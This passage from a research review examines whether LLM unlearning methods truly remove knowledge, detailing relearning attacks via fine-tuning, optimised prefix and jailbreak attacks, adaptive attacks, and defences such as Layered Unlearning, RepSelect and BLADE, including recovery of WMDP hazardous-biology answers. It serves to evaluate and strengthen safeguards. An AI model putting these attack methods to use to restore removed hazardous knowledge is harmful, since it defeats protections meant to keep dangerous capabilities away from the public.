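On the three datasets that tested knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method when unlearning had reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the historical years so aggressively that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still restored most of the forgotten answers.

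The recovery rate somewhat overstates the attack's success because it doesn't subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. If the original model scored 70% and the unlearned one 61.6%, the rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have only 81% of the original's advantage over the 25% expected from guessing. Deeb and Roger also tried several learning rates and training lengths and reported the result that scored best on the test questions. Correcting for either would not change the conclusion that most of the knowledge had remained.

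They also checked that the attack can recover knowledge that is certainly still there. They taught a model the invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it was 98% accurate. They then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the facts had to still be in the first half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on $T$ raised it to 83%.

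A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. If each fact were hidden in a different place in the model, fine-tuning on $T$ might leave the facts in $V$ hidden. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test could miss knowledge hidden this way.

### Facts learnt late

In the main experiment with the birthdays, the attack recovered most of what RMU had hidden, but the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger also retrained a Llama model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its accuracy reached at most 31.2%. If the original model scored 98%, a recovery rate of 35% would mean an accuracy of about 34%, which is barely higher than that model's. The two methods had therefore either removed most of the birthdays or put them beyond the reach of this attack.

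The models had learnt the birthdays through fine-tuning just before unlearning. Deeb and Roger suspect that such fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, TOFU and MUSE, which also test facts learnt this way, could make an unlearning method look more robust than it would be on knowledge from the original training, such as dangerous biology.

This evidence comes from one dataset of birthdays. An earlier version mistakenly listed some names twice, with different birth years, and with that version, retraining recovered the information after every method. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods. A small flaw in the data can therefore change the conclusion, even when researchers designed the facts to be independent.

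### Harmless text that restores forgotten facts

An attacker may not have hundreds of forgotten facts to train on. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested what an attacker could do by training on text that is only loosely related to the forgotten material and doesn't contain the answers. They call this benign relearning.

One of their experiments used a Phi-1.5 model that had learnt about the invented authors in the TOFU dataset and then unlearned ten of them by gradient ascent. The attacker fine-tuned it on questions and answers that mentioned only one book by each author, then asked for the other titles. For example, the training text mentioned *Promise by the Seine* by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, and the attacker tried to recover the title *Le Petit Sultan*. The model answered "Tensor Law" before the attack and gave the correct title after 30 steps of fine-tuning.

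After light unlearning, the attack recovered the missing titles more than 70% of the time. It worked less well after longer unlearning or with too much fine-tuning. After 48 steps of fine-tuning, the model answered the same question with "Promise by the River Algiers", apparently because it had started to copy the title in its training text.

Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Phi-1.5 on the same text. This copy had never been trained on the ten authors, and it produced none of the missing titles at any stage, while a model that had unlearned them reached 40%. That percentage is imprecise because there were only ten authors, but the fine-tuning text clearly hadn't supplied the titles.

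In a similar experiment with copied text, a Llama 2 model memorised an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel and then unlearned it. Fine-tuning the model on general descriptions of the main characters, written by GPT-4, made its continuations of the excerpt much closer to the original, and in some cases it reproduced the wording exactly. A description of Harry's character doesn't reveal the exact words of a scene, so this is good evidence that the model still had them.

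Their WMDP result needs more caution. They picked 15 biology and cybersecurity questions, had GPT-4 write general background on them from public articles, and filtered out any direct answers. Another model rated written answers to 70 WMDP questions from 1 to 10. In one version of the test, the original Zephyr-7B scored 5.92, unlearning with NPO lowered this to 1, and relearning raised it to 5.08. But the example they give from an unlearned model is close to gibberish, so part of the gain must come from making the model fluent again. They also had no model that had never learnt the subject to compare against.

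Hu and colleagues explain benign relearning with a small experiment. They trained a model to memorise lists of common names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. Next, they fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". If the pair had appeared seven times in each original list, the model produced it for all 100 test prompts after 17 steps. If the pair had appeared three times, the model produced it 23% of the time, and if it had appeared once, the model never did. Unlearning had made each name less likely but left the link between them, so fine-tuning on "Anthony" also brought back "Mark".

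After relearning, the model unlearned with RMU answered multiple-choice questions correctly, but Hu and colleagues couldn't get it to complete sentences with the forgotten material.

### Topic or sentence form?

Benign relearning seems to work because the training text is related to the unlearned subject. Several of the same researchers later built BLUR, a benchmark that compares training text at three levels of relevance, and its results seemed to confirm that text closer to the subject led to more recovery. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found two problems with that comparison. The sets of text differed in size, so one pass through a larger set gave the model more training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so measuring it only at the end could miss the peak.

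When they gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the highest score along the way, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. Fine-tuning on "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin filler text, recovered answers about Harry Potter about as well as fine-tuning on descriptions of Harry himself. They measured recovery by overlap with the original model's answers, so the filler may have scored well partly because it made the model fluent again.

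Their TOFU experiment is more convincing. The forgotten questions asked for the full name of an author born in a certain place on a certain date. One training set contained other questions about the same authors, such as which city Al-Kuwaiti was born in. The other contained questions with the same wording as the forgotten ones, but about authors the model was meant to remember.

Yoon and colleagues tried three unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, and counted a reply as correct only if it gave the full name exactly. With all three methods, training on questions with the same form as the test questions restored more names than training on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions with the same form brought names back within a few steps, while questions about the same authors recovered nothing, however long the training. This is surprising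 because the questions about the same authors contained their names, though never as the answer to a question about who they were.

The researchers gave both kinds of training to a reference model that had never seen the forgotten authors. Its success rate was 0% at every step, so neither kind of training taught it the names.

Yoon and colleagues trace the effect to the wording of the answers. Most answers to these questions begin with a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", and end with the name. They measured the loss on both parts and found that unlearning suppressed the stock phrase much more than the name. Fine-tuning on other authors restored the phrase, and the model then produced the name as well. When they paraphrased the forgotten questions in many ways before unlearning, the model lost the names more evenly, and after 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the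 same form no longer restored them.

Topic also seems to matter. In the experiment with lists of names, Hu and colleagues also varied the training text. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, while Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did so 9% of the time. Lists of English women's names, which had the right form but not the key word, restored it 20% of the time. In this experiment, form and content together worked much better than either alone. Yoon and colleagues measure form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one text into another, which suits TOFU's uniform questions but is a poor measure of a whole paragraph's structure.

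The finding helps explain Deeb and Roger's results. Their questions in $T$ and $V$ covered independent facts but had the same multiple-choice form. Questions of the same form on different subjects are useful training data for an evaluator because they can undo the suppression while revealing little about the forgotten facts. They are also a problem for a company that lets customers fine-tune its model. The company can reject training data about a person who asked to be forgotten, but it has no obvious reason to reject harmless questions about other people.

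### What a test can teach by accident

Feng and colleagues showed that even facts about different people may not be independent. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so it couldn't have been recovering earlier knowledge of the dataset's fictitious authors.

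The model must have learned patterns that help it pick the right option. Such patterns are easy to create by accident. For instance, if question writers tend to put wrong years on both sides of the right one, the earliest and latest years will rarely be correct. A model can learn this from $T$ and use it on $V$ without knowing any history.

Feng and colleagues make a similar criticism of enhanced GCG, the prefix attack that Łucki and colleagues fitted to RMU. A prefix of 100 tokens, each chosen from about 32,000, can carry roughly 1,500 bits. Giving the right letter for 55% of about 1,300 questions takes around 1,430 bits, so the prefix could in principle contain the answers. The calculation doesn't show that it did, and the search for the prefix used only six of the questions.

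Feng and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them, then used seven of the questions to optimise a prefix on that model. Adding the prefix to the questions raised the ordinary Llama model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the prefix transferred knowledge from the trained model to the ordinary one. It might instead have helped a weak model handle the multiple-choice format, and they don't report results for a prefix optimised on the ordinary model.

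Feng and colleagues' other main complaint is that the results depend on how the evaluator asks and scores the questions. The prefix attack on RMU reached 53.9% when they took the most probable letter as the answer, but only 26.3% when the model had to write out its answer. After fine-tuning, unlearned models chose the right letter about as often as the original model did, but recovery was much weaker when they compared the probabilities of the full text of each option, particularly for NPO. Fine-tuning also needed fewer examples when its data had the same format as the unlearning data, so an attacker who knows that format has an advantage.

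Even the ranking of unlearning methods can change with the answer format. In one test, Feng and colleagues looked for the shortest suffix that would make a model give the right answer. When the model had to choose a letter, RMU and NPO both made the right answer slightly harder to elicit. When it had to write the answer, RMU made this harder on biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to make it easier than before unlearning.

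They propose that a test should add as little new information as possible and reflect the ways people will use the model. They want evaluators to state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add, and to report leakage in several answer formats. They also recommend tests for memorised text as a strict check. If a model can still reproduce a passage it was meant to forget from a short prompt, unlearning has failed, though passing this check doesn't show that it has succeeded.

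These criticisms affect the relearning studies differently. The TOFU results of Hu and colleagues and of Yoon and colleagues hold up against the criticism that fine-tuning taught the model the answers. Both studies required the model to write an exact title or name, such as "Le Petit Sultan", and a pattern that helps it choose between four options would not help it do that. In both, a model that had never been trained on the TOFU authors scored zero after the same fine-tuning.

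Deeb and Roger's birthday dataset also has a suitable control, but their three datasets of older knowledge don't. Retraining the original model shows how high the score can go, but not how much a model without the facts would gain. Hidden patterns in the questions could therefore account for some of the 88%, although they would have to be very strong to account for most of it. The models also only had to choose multiple-choice letters, so the result doesn't show that they could explain the answers in their own words.

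Both objections apply to the WMDP results of Hu and colleagues, who had no such control and used only one answer format. Łucki and colleagues' fine-tuning could have taught their NPO and DPO models the answer format, but not their RMU model, which was fine-tuned only on plain text.

### Learning rate, data and length of training

A relearning result also depends on how the attacker trains the model. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, repeated the same attack with many different settings on a Llama model of about a billion parameters that had to forget 20 TOFU authors. They measured recovery by extraction strength:

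$$\text{ES} = 1-\frac{k}{|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the correct answer and $k$ is how much of it the evaluator has to supply before the model completes the rest exactly under greedy decoding. A score near 1 means that the model needs almost no help.

The table shows extraction strength after one pass through the combined forget and retain sets. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights.

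| Learning rate | Retrained reference | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.060 | 0.085 | 0.035 |
| 0.000005 | 0.062 | 0.104 | 0.047 |
| 0.00001 | 0.068 | 0.137 | 0.461 |
| 0.00002 | 0.103 | 0.259 | 0.611 |
| 0.00005 | 0.135 | 0.270 | 0.358 |
| 0.0001 | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 |

At the lowest learning rate, RMU looks more robust than NPO. Doubling the rate increases RMU's score tenfold and makes NPO look more robust. At the highest rate, both methods look fairly robust again, but only because the training has damaged the models so much that they do worse on everything. An evaluator who tried only the lowest or highest rate would conclude that RMU had worked.

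The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, matters just as much. At the highest rate in the table, plain stochastic gradient descent left the RMU model at 0.035, while Adagrad, another common optimiser, raised it to 0.597. Chen and colleagues argue that a setting that recovers nothing from any unlearned model provides no evidence about robustness, because the attack itself failed.

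Chen and colleagues also varied the training data, using a learning rate of 0.00001. Training the RMU model on the retain set alone gave 0.039, and the forget set alone gave 0.038, but the two together gave 0.461. This may not mean that the attacker needs both, because the comparison has the same flaw that Yoon and colleagues found in BLUR. Chen and colleagues trained for one pass each time, and the forget set is only a ninth as large as the retain set, so the model trained on the forget set alone took far fewer steps. The forget set alone might have been enough with more passes.

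The same attack can also give different results on two models unlearned with the same method. In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues attacked another RMU model of the same size that had unlearned the same authors. Training on the retain set alone raised its extraction strength from 0.056 to 0.291. A claim that RMU does or doesn't survive harmless fine-tuning therefore needs to specify the attack and how the developer ran RMU.

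### A model that never had the knowledge

The most decisive control is to apply the same fine-tuning to a model that never had the knowledge. If this model improves as much as the unlearned one, the fine-tuning taught the answers or the test format. If it improves less, the unlearned model's extra improvement must come from something that training on the forget set left behind. The evaluator should use the same data, number of steps and range of learning rates for both models.

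Deeb and Roger's recovery rate can then be adjusted to count only the excess:

$$R = \frac{A_u - A_{\text{ref}}}{A_o - A_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $A_u$, $A_{\text{ref}}$ and $A_o$ are the accuracies of the unlearned model, the never-exposed model and the original model, all after the same fine-tuning. For the birthdays, $A_{\text{ref}}$ is 31.2%. If $A_o$ is 98%, an unadjusted recovery rate of 35% becomes about 5%. In the experiment that deliberately hid the birthdays in the first half of the layers, the unlearned model's 83% becomes a recovery of about 78%.

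The never-exposed model should resemble the unlearned one in every other way. Hu and colleagues used a plain copy of Phi-1.5, which had seen neither the forgotten authors nor the other 190. It was at a disadvantage because it had to learn the style of TOFU's answers as well as any facts. Yoon and colleagues used the retrained reference, which had already learnt the style from the other authors, so their comparison is fairer.

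With this control, an evaluator can even train on the forgotten facts. The reference will learn them too, but it starts with no knowledge of them, so the useful measure is how much faster the unlearned model learns them. Chen and colleagues ran this test by training on the forget and retain sets for up to ten passes. The table again gives extraction strength.

| Passes through the data | Retrained reference | NPO | RMU |
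|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.085 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.137 | 0.461 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.200 | 0.649 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.255 | 0.792 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.404 | 0.936 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.820 | 0.999 |

The reference took ten passes to reach 0.365. The RMU model passed that level in its first pass, and the NPO model between its third and fifth. Before the attack, the RMU model had seemed to contain less knowledge of the facts than the reference, but it relearned them at least ten times as fast. The NPO model needed about a third to a half of the reference's training, so NPO also seems to have left information behind, though less of it or in a less accessible form.

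The reference shows that ten passes of training can teach a model a good deal from scratch, so the NPO model's final score of 0.820 is not enough on its own to show almost complete recovery. With enough training, all three models would approach 1 and the difference between them would vanish. It is therefore better to compare the whole learning curves than the scores at a single point.

A head start in relearning still doesn't prove that a particular fact survived. The unlearned model may have kept general features of the forgotten authors that make the facts easier to learn again, or it may learn everything faster. To check the second possibility, an evaluator could teach both models new invented facts in the same format. If the unlearned model learns these faster too, its head start on the forgotten facts is weaker evidence that it had kept them.

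Slow relearning is even weaker evidence of removal. Unlearning may have damaged the model, or the developer may have used a method that makes fine-tuning difficult without deleting anything. Deeb and Roger give this as one reason not to rely on relearning time alone. The same test with new facts helps here, because if the model also learns those slowly, its slowness on the forgotten facts doesn't show that they are gone.

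WMDP has no comparison model that was never exposed to the knowledge it tests, so an evaluator has to approximate one. The evaluator can reasonably do this by writing questions about invented biology, with the same format and the same method of producing wrong options, and testing the unlearned model on them before and after the attack. No model can know the answers, so any improvement on these questions must come from the format or from patterns in the options. The evaluator can subtract that improvement from the gain on the real questions, but the reliability of the result depends on how closely the two sets match.

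## Do methods built to resist known attacks resist new ones?

Several newer unlearning methods are designed to withstand the attacks that broke NPO and RMU, especially fine-tuning. Their developers usually report success, but they also choose which attacks to run. A method that passes every test in its own paper can therefore still fail against an attack that someone else designs.

### Training against a simulated attack

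The most direct way to harden a model is to attack it during unlearning and keep training until the attack stops working. RULE does this with sampled replies, and TAR does it with simulated fine-tuning. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) reviewed several such defences, including TAR, and noted that none had consistently withstood relearning. Simulating an attack at every training step takes a lot of compute, so the simulated attacks tend to be much shorter than real ones.

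Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) simulates an attack of just one step. A 2025 method combines it with NPO and tries to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\rho}\;\mathcal{L}_f(\theta+\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is a small change to the weights, $\rho$ is the largest change allowed, and $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the forget loss. Before each update, the method moves the weights a short way in the direction that best brings the forgotten answers back, then calculates the NPO update from there. If this works, the loss is nearly flat around the unlearned weights, and an attacker has to change them more to recover anything. But the training covers only changes up to $\rho$, and an attacker can go further by taking more steps.

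Two later papers report poor results for SAM with NPO. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) used it to unlearn WMDP's biology material from Llama 3.1 8B, then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on similar material. After the attack, the average probability the model gave to each token of the right answer was 15.6% with SAM and 14.8% with plain NPO, compared with 16.8% for a model that had unlearned nothing.

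That test put SAM at a disadvantage because Sondej and colleagues used settings tuned for plain NPO. They also stopped every method as soon as the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had drifted slightly from the original model's. Plain NPO had barely lowered the answer probability by then, so there was little unlearning for SAM to protect.

Training for longer also has risks. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, ran SAM with NPO on the Harry Potter books in MUSE. After a certain number of steps, the model's knowledge of the retain set fell almost to zero, as it did under gradient ascent. The model also collapsed during a relearning attack, which would have looked like robustness in a test that counted only forgotten answers.

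Their own method, PRISM, flattens the loss in the same way and adds a defence against jailbreaks. It trains a probe, a small classifier that tries to tell forget-set text from harmless text by the model's activations at one layer. To make the probe robust, PRISM also trains it on activations shifted in the direction that confuses it most:

$$z^{\text{adv}} = z + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g)$$

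where $z$ is the activation, $g$ is the gradient of the probe's loss, and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the shift. Unlearning then changes the model until the probe classifies its forget-set activations as harmless. Yan and colleagues report that PRISM beats earlier methods under several jailbreak and relearning attacks on WMDP and MUSE. However, a probe that finds nothing at one layer is weak evidence of removal. Classifiers also found almost nothing in RMU's activations, and removing one direction per layer brought the answers back.

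### Unlearning in layers

Qian and colleagues begin with Deeb and Roger's finding that training on some forgotten facts restores others. They suspect that ordinary unlearning creates a single mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set, so disabling it for some facts disables it for all.

Layered Unlearning tries to create several mechanisms instead. It splits the forget set into $k$ parts, $F_1$ to $F_k$, and applies an existing unlearning method $U$ in $k$ stages:

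$$\theta_i = U\big(\theta_{i-1},\; F_1\cup\dots\cup F_i,\; R\cup F_{i+1}\cup\dots\cup F_k\big)$$

where the second argument is what the model must forget at stage $i$, the third is what it must keep, and $R$ is the retain set. With three parts, A, B and C, the first stage removes A and keeps B and C, the second removes A and B, and the third removes all three. The first stage forces the model to suppress A without suppressing B. If that mechanism survives the later stages, an attacker who trains on B will not reach A. C has no such protection from an attacker who trains on A, because the model never had to suppress C while keeping A.

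A toy experiment, in which a classifier had to forget two groups of points on a plane, A and B, matched this prediction. Retraining on B raised accuracy on A to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but to only 30% after layered unlearning. However, retraining on A after layered unlearning still restored accuracy on B almost completely.

Qian and colleagues then split WMDP into three random parts, A, B and C, and unlearned them from Zephyr-7B using RMU and SimNPO, each with and without layering. They fine-tuned each model on one part and tested it on the others. Training on multiple-choice questions from C brought the plain RMU model to 43% accuracy on A, but left the layered RMU model at 26%, about the level of guessing.

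They next replaced the questions with raw text about the same material, which raised the two scores on A to 50% and 36%. RMU works on raw text, which may be why training on raw text undoes it so well. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the six ways of training on one part and testing on another.

| Method | Attack with multiple-choice questions | Attack with raw text |
|---|---|---|
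| RMU | 42.5 | 47.3 |
| Layered RMU | 38.5 | 46.5 |
| SimNPO | 50.8 | 50.5 |
| Layered SimNPO | 41.8 | 41.7 |

Layering lowered RMU's average by four points under the first attack and by less than one under the second. Layered RMU still protects A but makes C easier to recover. Training on raw text from B brought C back to 54% in the layered model and 48% in the plain one. A developer could put the most dangerous material in the first part, but can't control which part an attacker already has.

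Layered SimNPO kept its nine-point advantage under both attacks. Raw text is therefore a stronger attack on RMU but not on every method, so an evaluator who tried only one format would misjudge one of the methods.

Qian and colleagues used one fixed set of fine-tuning settings and did not test training on unrelated text. A full test would also have to cover every combination of parts an attacker might hold, which means 6 combinations for three parts and 1,022 for ten.

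### Editing where the attacker doesn't

Sondej and colleagues propose RepSelect, a method that changes which parts of the model's internal representations unlearning alters. They found the directions along which activations vary most on the forget set. In WMDP's biology text, these directions represented broad ideas such as "virus" and "RNA", and common words such as "the". The top 50 directions also accounted for 36% of the variation in harmless biology text.

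They then measured how weight changes were distributed across the directions they analysed. A fine-tuning attack put 34% of its change within those directions into the top 50, and four older unlearning methods put 33–41% there. The older methods had therefore been editing the directions that an attacker rewrites first, which also damaged harmless knowledge.

RepSelect avoids those directions. It first trains a temporary add-on to the model that brings out the unwanted knowledge or behaviour, so that there is something to remove. It then computes the gradient on the forget set, finds its 512 strongest directions, and shrinks the part of each vector in the update that lies along them:

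$$c_i' = \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\,c_i$$

where $c_i$ is the size of the part along direction $i$, $c_i'$ is its size afterwards, $\lambda_i$ is the strength of that direction, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the 512 strengths. A direction 20 times as strong as the weakest one keeps 5% of its part, and the weakest keeps all of it. The method makes one update with what is left and discards the add-on. Only about 6% of RepSelect's own change falls in the top 50 directions.

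Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on three models and five datasets. Three datasets covered knowledge, and two covered bad tendencies, namely flattery and encouraging cruelty to animals. They measured how much each method still lowered the probability of unwanted answers after a fine-tuning attack. In every case, RepSelect's reduction was 4 to 40 times as large as the best older method's.

That ratio is large partly because the older methods achieved little under the strict limit on side effects. For biology in Llama, the answer probability was 16.8% without unlearning. After the attack, it was 14.8% with NPO and 3.8% with RepSelect. The difference in written answers was smaller, with word overlap with the right answer at 25.2% for NPO and 16.9% for RepSelect, compared with 28.3% for the original model.

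In the RepSelect experiments, each method's settings were chosen by running 30 trials and keeping the one that leaked least after the fine-tuning attack. This treats all the methods equally, but it makes the reported results for that attack a best case. Attacks not used in this selection are a better guide to how RepSelect would resist a new one. Among these, quantisation, training on harmless biology text and training on Wikipedia recovered at most 0.1 percentage points.

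### An informed attack that was weaker than an uninformed one

Sondej and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows how RepSelect works. The attacker estimates RepSelect's strongest directions from their own data and shrinks those directions in their fine-tuning updates. This concentrates the attack in the part of the model that RepSelect edited. The table gives the percentage probability of the unwanted answer at the point where the attack was most successful.

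| Model and dataset | Before an attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | 1.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, animal cruelty | 12.8 | 17.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, biology | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, animal cruelty | 9.0 | 18.3 | 10.2 |

The adaptive attack recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning in all four cases. Sondej and colleagues conclude that knowing the defence gives an attacker no advantage. That doesn't follow. An attacker who knows the defence can still choose to ignore what they know, so the best informed attack is at least as strong as the best uninformed one:

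$$\max_{a\in A_{\text{informed}}} R(a)\;\ge\;\max_{a\in A_{\text{uninformed}}} R(a)$$

where $R(a)$ is how much attack $a$ recovers and the informed set contains every attack in the uninformed one. A result the other way round means that the informed attacker used the knowledge badly. Athalye and colleagues gave a similar warning about white-box attacks that do worse than queries alone.

The attack had little effect on any model, probably because the attacker gave up the directions in which fine-tuning makes the fastest progress. On the animal-cruelty data, it raised unwanted answers by 1.0 point in the Llama model treated with RepSelect and by 0.9 points in one that had unlearned nothing. Ordinary fine-tuning raised them by 5.0 points in the RepSelect model.

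A second adaptive attack removed the 512 strongest directions completely and trained only in the remaining ones. On biology in Llama, it reached 2.7%, again less than the 3.8% from ordinary fine-tuning in the same tests. Sondej and colleagues tried three step sizes, and the largest destroyed the model.

They also prove a bound on how much of an attacker's weight change can overlap with the part that RepSelect edited. With $\sigma_i$ for the strengths of all the directions in the forget-set gradient, the overlapping share is

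$$\epsilon_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

The proof assumes that RepSelect removes the top $k$ directions completely and that the attacker's total change is proportional to the forget-set gradient. An informed attacker has no reason to satisfy the second assumption. The bound also limits the share of each step that falls in the edited part, but not the total distance moved there. If that share is 5%, an attacker could in principle compensate by taking more steps, although the other 95% of each step might damage the model.

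The tests also don't cover every kind of prompt. Sondej and colleagues put worked examples before the question, which recovered almost nothing from RepSelect. They left out jailbreaks, reasoning that these target refusal training, which RepSelect doesn't use. But RMU doesn't use refusal training either, and the prefix that Łucki and colleagues optimised for it recovered most of the lost accuracy. An attacker could try the same on RepSelect by optimising a prefix for the way it changes the activations.

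RepSelect may still be much more robust than the older methods, since ordinary fine-tuning is a serious attack and recovered little of the biology knowledge. The evidence that it robustly removes bad tendencies is weaker. After fine-tuning, the unlearned Llama model was more likely to give cruel answers than the original model was before any attack (17.8% compared with 15.6%). But the same fine-tuning also makes the original model worse, and Sondej and colleagues put RepSelect's remaining reduction on this dataset at about 13%.

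### Strong against prompts, weak against training

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, built a method mainly to stop unlearning from damaging the rest of the model. It alternates three short training steps on the retain set with one forgetting step. It also increases the weight on the retain set quickly whenever performance there slips, and lowers it again only slowly. The forget loss is

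$$\mathcal{L}_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\;\tau\log V - H(p_t)\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the text, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $H(p_t)$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's prediction for token $t$. The largest possible entropy is $\log V$. BLADE sets $\tau$ to 0.7, so it stops pushing on a token once the model's uncertainty reaches 70% of the maximum.

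On TOFU, BLADE resisted every kind of prompt tested. Two jailbreak templates succeeded on 2–3% of questions against BLADE and about half against SimNPO. Suffixes of 20 tokens, optimised towards the right answer with GCG, succeeded against BLADE on at most 2 of 25 questions.

BLADE did much worse when the attacker could train the unlearned model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models for one pass on the forget set. BLADE's overall score, which combines forgetting with performance on retained material, fell by 69% on average, while the score of PDU, a competing method, fell by 61%. They ran each test only once, and training on the full forget set would teach some answers even to a model that had never seen them. Still, they accept that BLADE is vulnerable. They attribute this to BLADE changing the model only just enough to remove visible traces of the data, which leaves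 no safety margin.

BLADE's design suggests another explanation. It leaves the original weights $W_0$ frozen and adds a small correction to each matrix:

$$W' = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $r$, which limits the rank of the correction, is 8 or 16. Everything the model knew is still in $W_0$. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the developer can switch off the correction and return to the original model. Anyone who received the correction as a separate file could do the same. Merging it into the weights prevents this, but the whole of the unlearning is still a low-rank change, like the one that an attacker found and removed from LUNAR.

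They also take BLADE's PrivLeak scores of 50 to 88 as a sign that it doesn't reveal who was in the training data, but in MUSE a score far above zero also counts as a leak. BLADE sometimes answers questions about forgotten authors with fragments of words, which would make the deletion obvious to any user.

### Attacking one's own defence

Whiteout, by contrast, trains the model to give a fluent false answer. Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, designed it for people who find that a model knows their birthday, email address or home address. The developer fine-tunes the model on about ten examples that link the person to one invented value. The aim is to make the real value no more likely than any of the remaining wrong answers. This standard is sensible because it compares the model with one that is guessing.

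Ha and colleagues tested Whiteout on seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Their strongest attacker knows the method, can change the weights, and may know part of the answer, such as the birth year. They report that the protection withstood all their attacks, including adaptive relearning and adaptive attempts to erase it. They left out attackers who know how people are connected, such as someone who asks for the address of the person's neighbour.

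One reason to want an outside test of Whiteout is that Deeb and Roger largely reversed the effects of training on wrong answers for facts from a model's original training. The equivalent attack on Whiteout would use the real birthdays of many protected people to recover another protected person's birthday. Whiteout is more precise than the method they studied and may withstand this attack.

Developers are well placed to attack their own method because they understand it best. Qian and colleagues found the raw-text attack while looking for the limits of Layered Unlearning, and Toufikuzzaman and colleagues published the relearning result that counts most against BLADE. But a developer whose attack fails can publish the method and has little reason to keep trying. Outsiders have a publishable result only if their attack works, which may be partly why Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen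 defences they examined, even though most had been published with an adaptive test.

Researchers can also tune a defense more thoroughly than the attacks on it within the same paper. For RepSelect, Sondej and colleagues searched 30 settings to find the version that best resisted fine-tuning, but tried only three step sizes for their second adaptive attack. They have published their code, so others can extend the search, and they invite people to design more attacks.

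### Keeping the knowledge separate from the start

All these methods try to remove knowledge that is already spread through a trained model. Data filtering instead keeps the model from learning it, by removing hazardous documents from the training data before training begins. If the filter misses nothing, the resulting model is the retrained reference itself. No attack can recover knowledge that the model never had, so an attacker would have to teach the model that knowledge from scratch.

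On TOFU, Chen and colleagues found that a reference model retrained without the facts learned them far more slowly than a model unlearned with RMU, which gives some idea of how much protection comes from leaving data out of training. But the model was small, and the facts to leave out were all clearly labelled. A filter for a real training set has to judge a huge number of documents, many of which mix useful biology with dangerous details. If the filter is too lenient, the model learns from what it misses, but too strict a filter also removes ordinary biology that the model should learn.

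Selective gradient masking, from December 2025, keeps the hazardous documents in the training data but controls where the model stores what it learns from them. Documents labelled as hazardous can change only a reserved part of the weights, which the developer later deletes. This is closer to removal than most unlearning because the developer knows in advance where the knowledge should be. Its success depends on how much of the knowledge leaks into the other weights, which a relearning attack after deletion can measure.

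After unlearning, a developer can also use distillation, which trains a new model from random weights to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. Knowledge that never appears in those outputs is unlikely to pass to the new model. Sondej and colleagues describe distillation as effective but note that it costs about as much as the original training.

Filtering and gradient masking both require the developer to choose the topics before training. Developers can do this for hazardous biology because they can anticipate it. Neither method helps a person who asks for their data to be deleted a year after training, unless the developer had already set that person's data apart.

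## How should an adaptive evaluation be run and reported?

An evaluator can't try every attack, and random testing is poor at finding rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A deliberate search will do better, but even a good one gives only a lower bound on the leakage. If the search finds nothing, the evaluator still needs a reason to expect that untried attacks would also fail.

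### Attacks stronger than the expected ones

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) test language models by changing their activations or weights, even if the models' real users could only send prompts. This method, which they call model tampering, is meant to provide a safety margin, like designing a building to carry several times its expected load.

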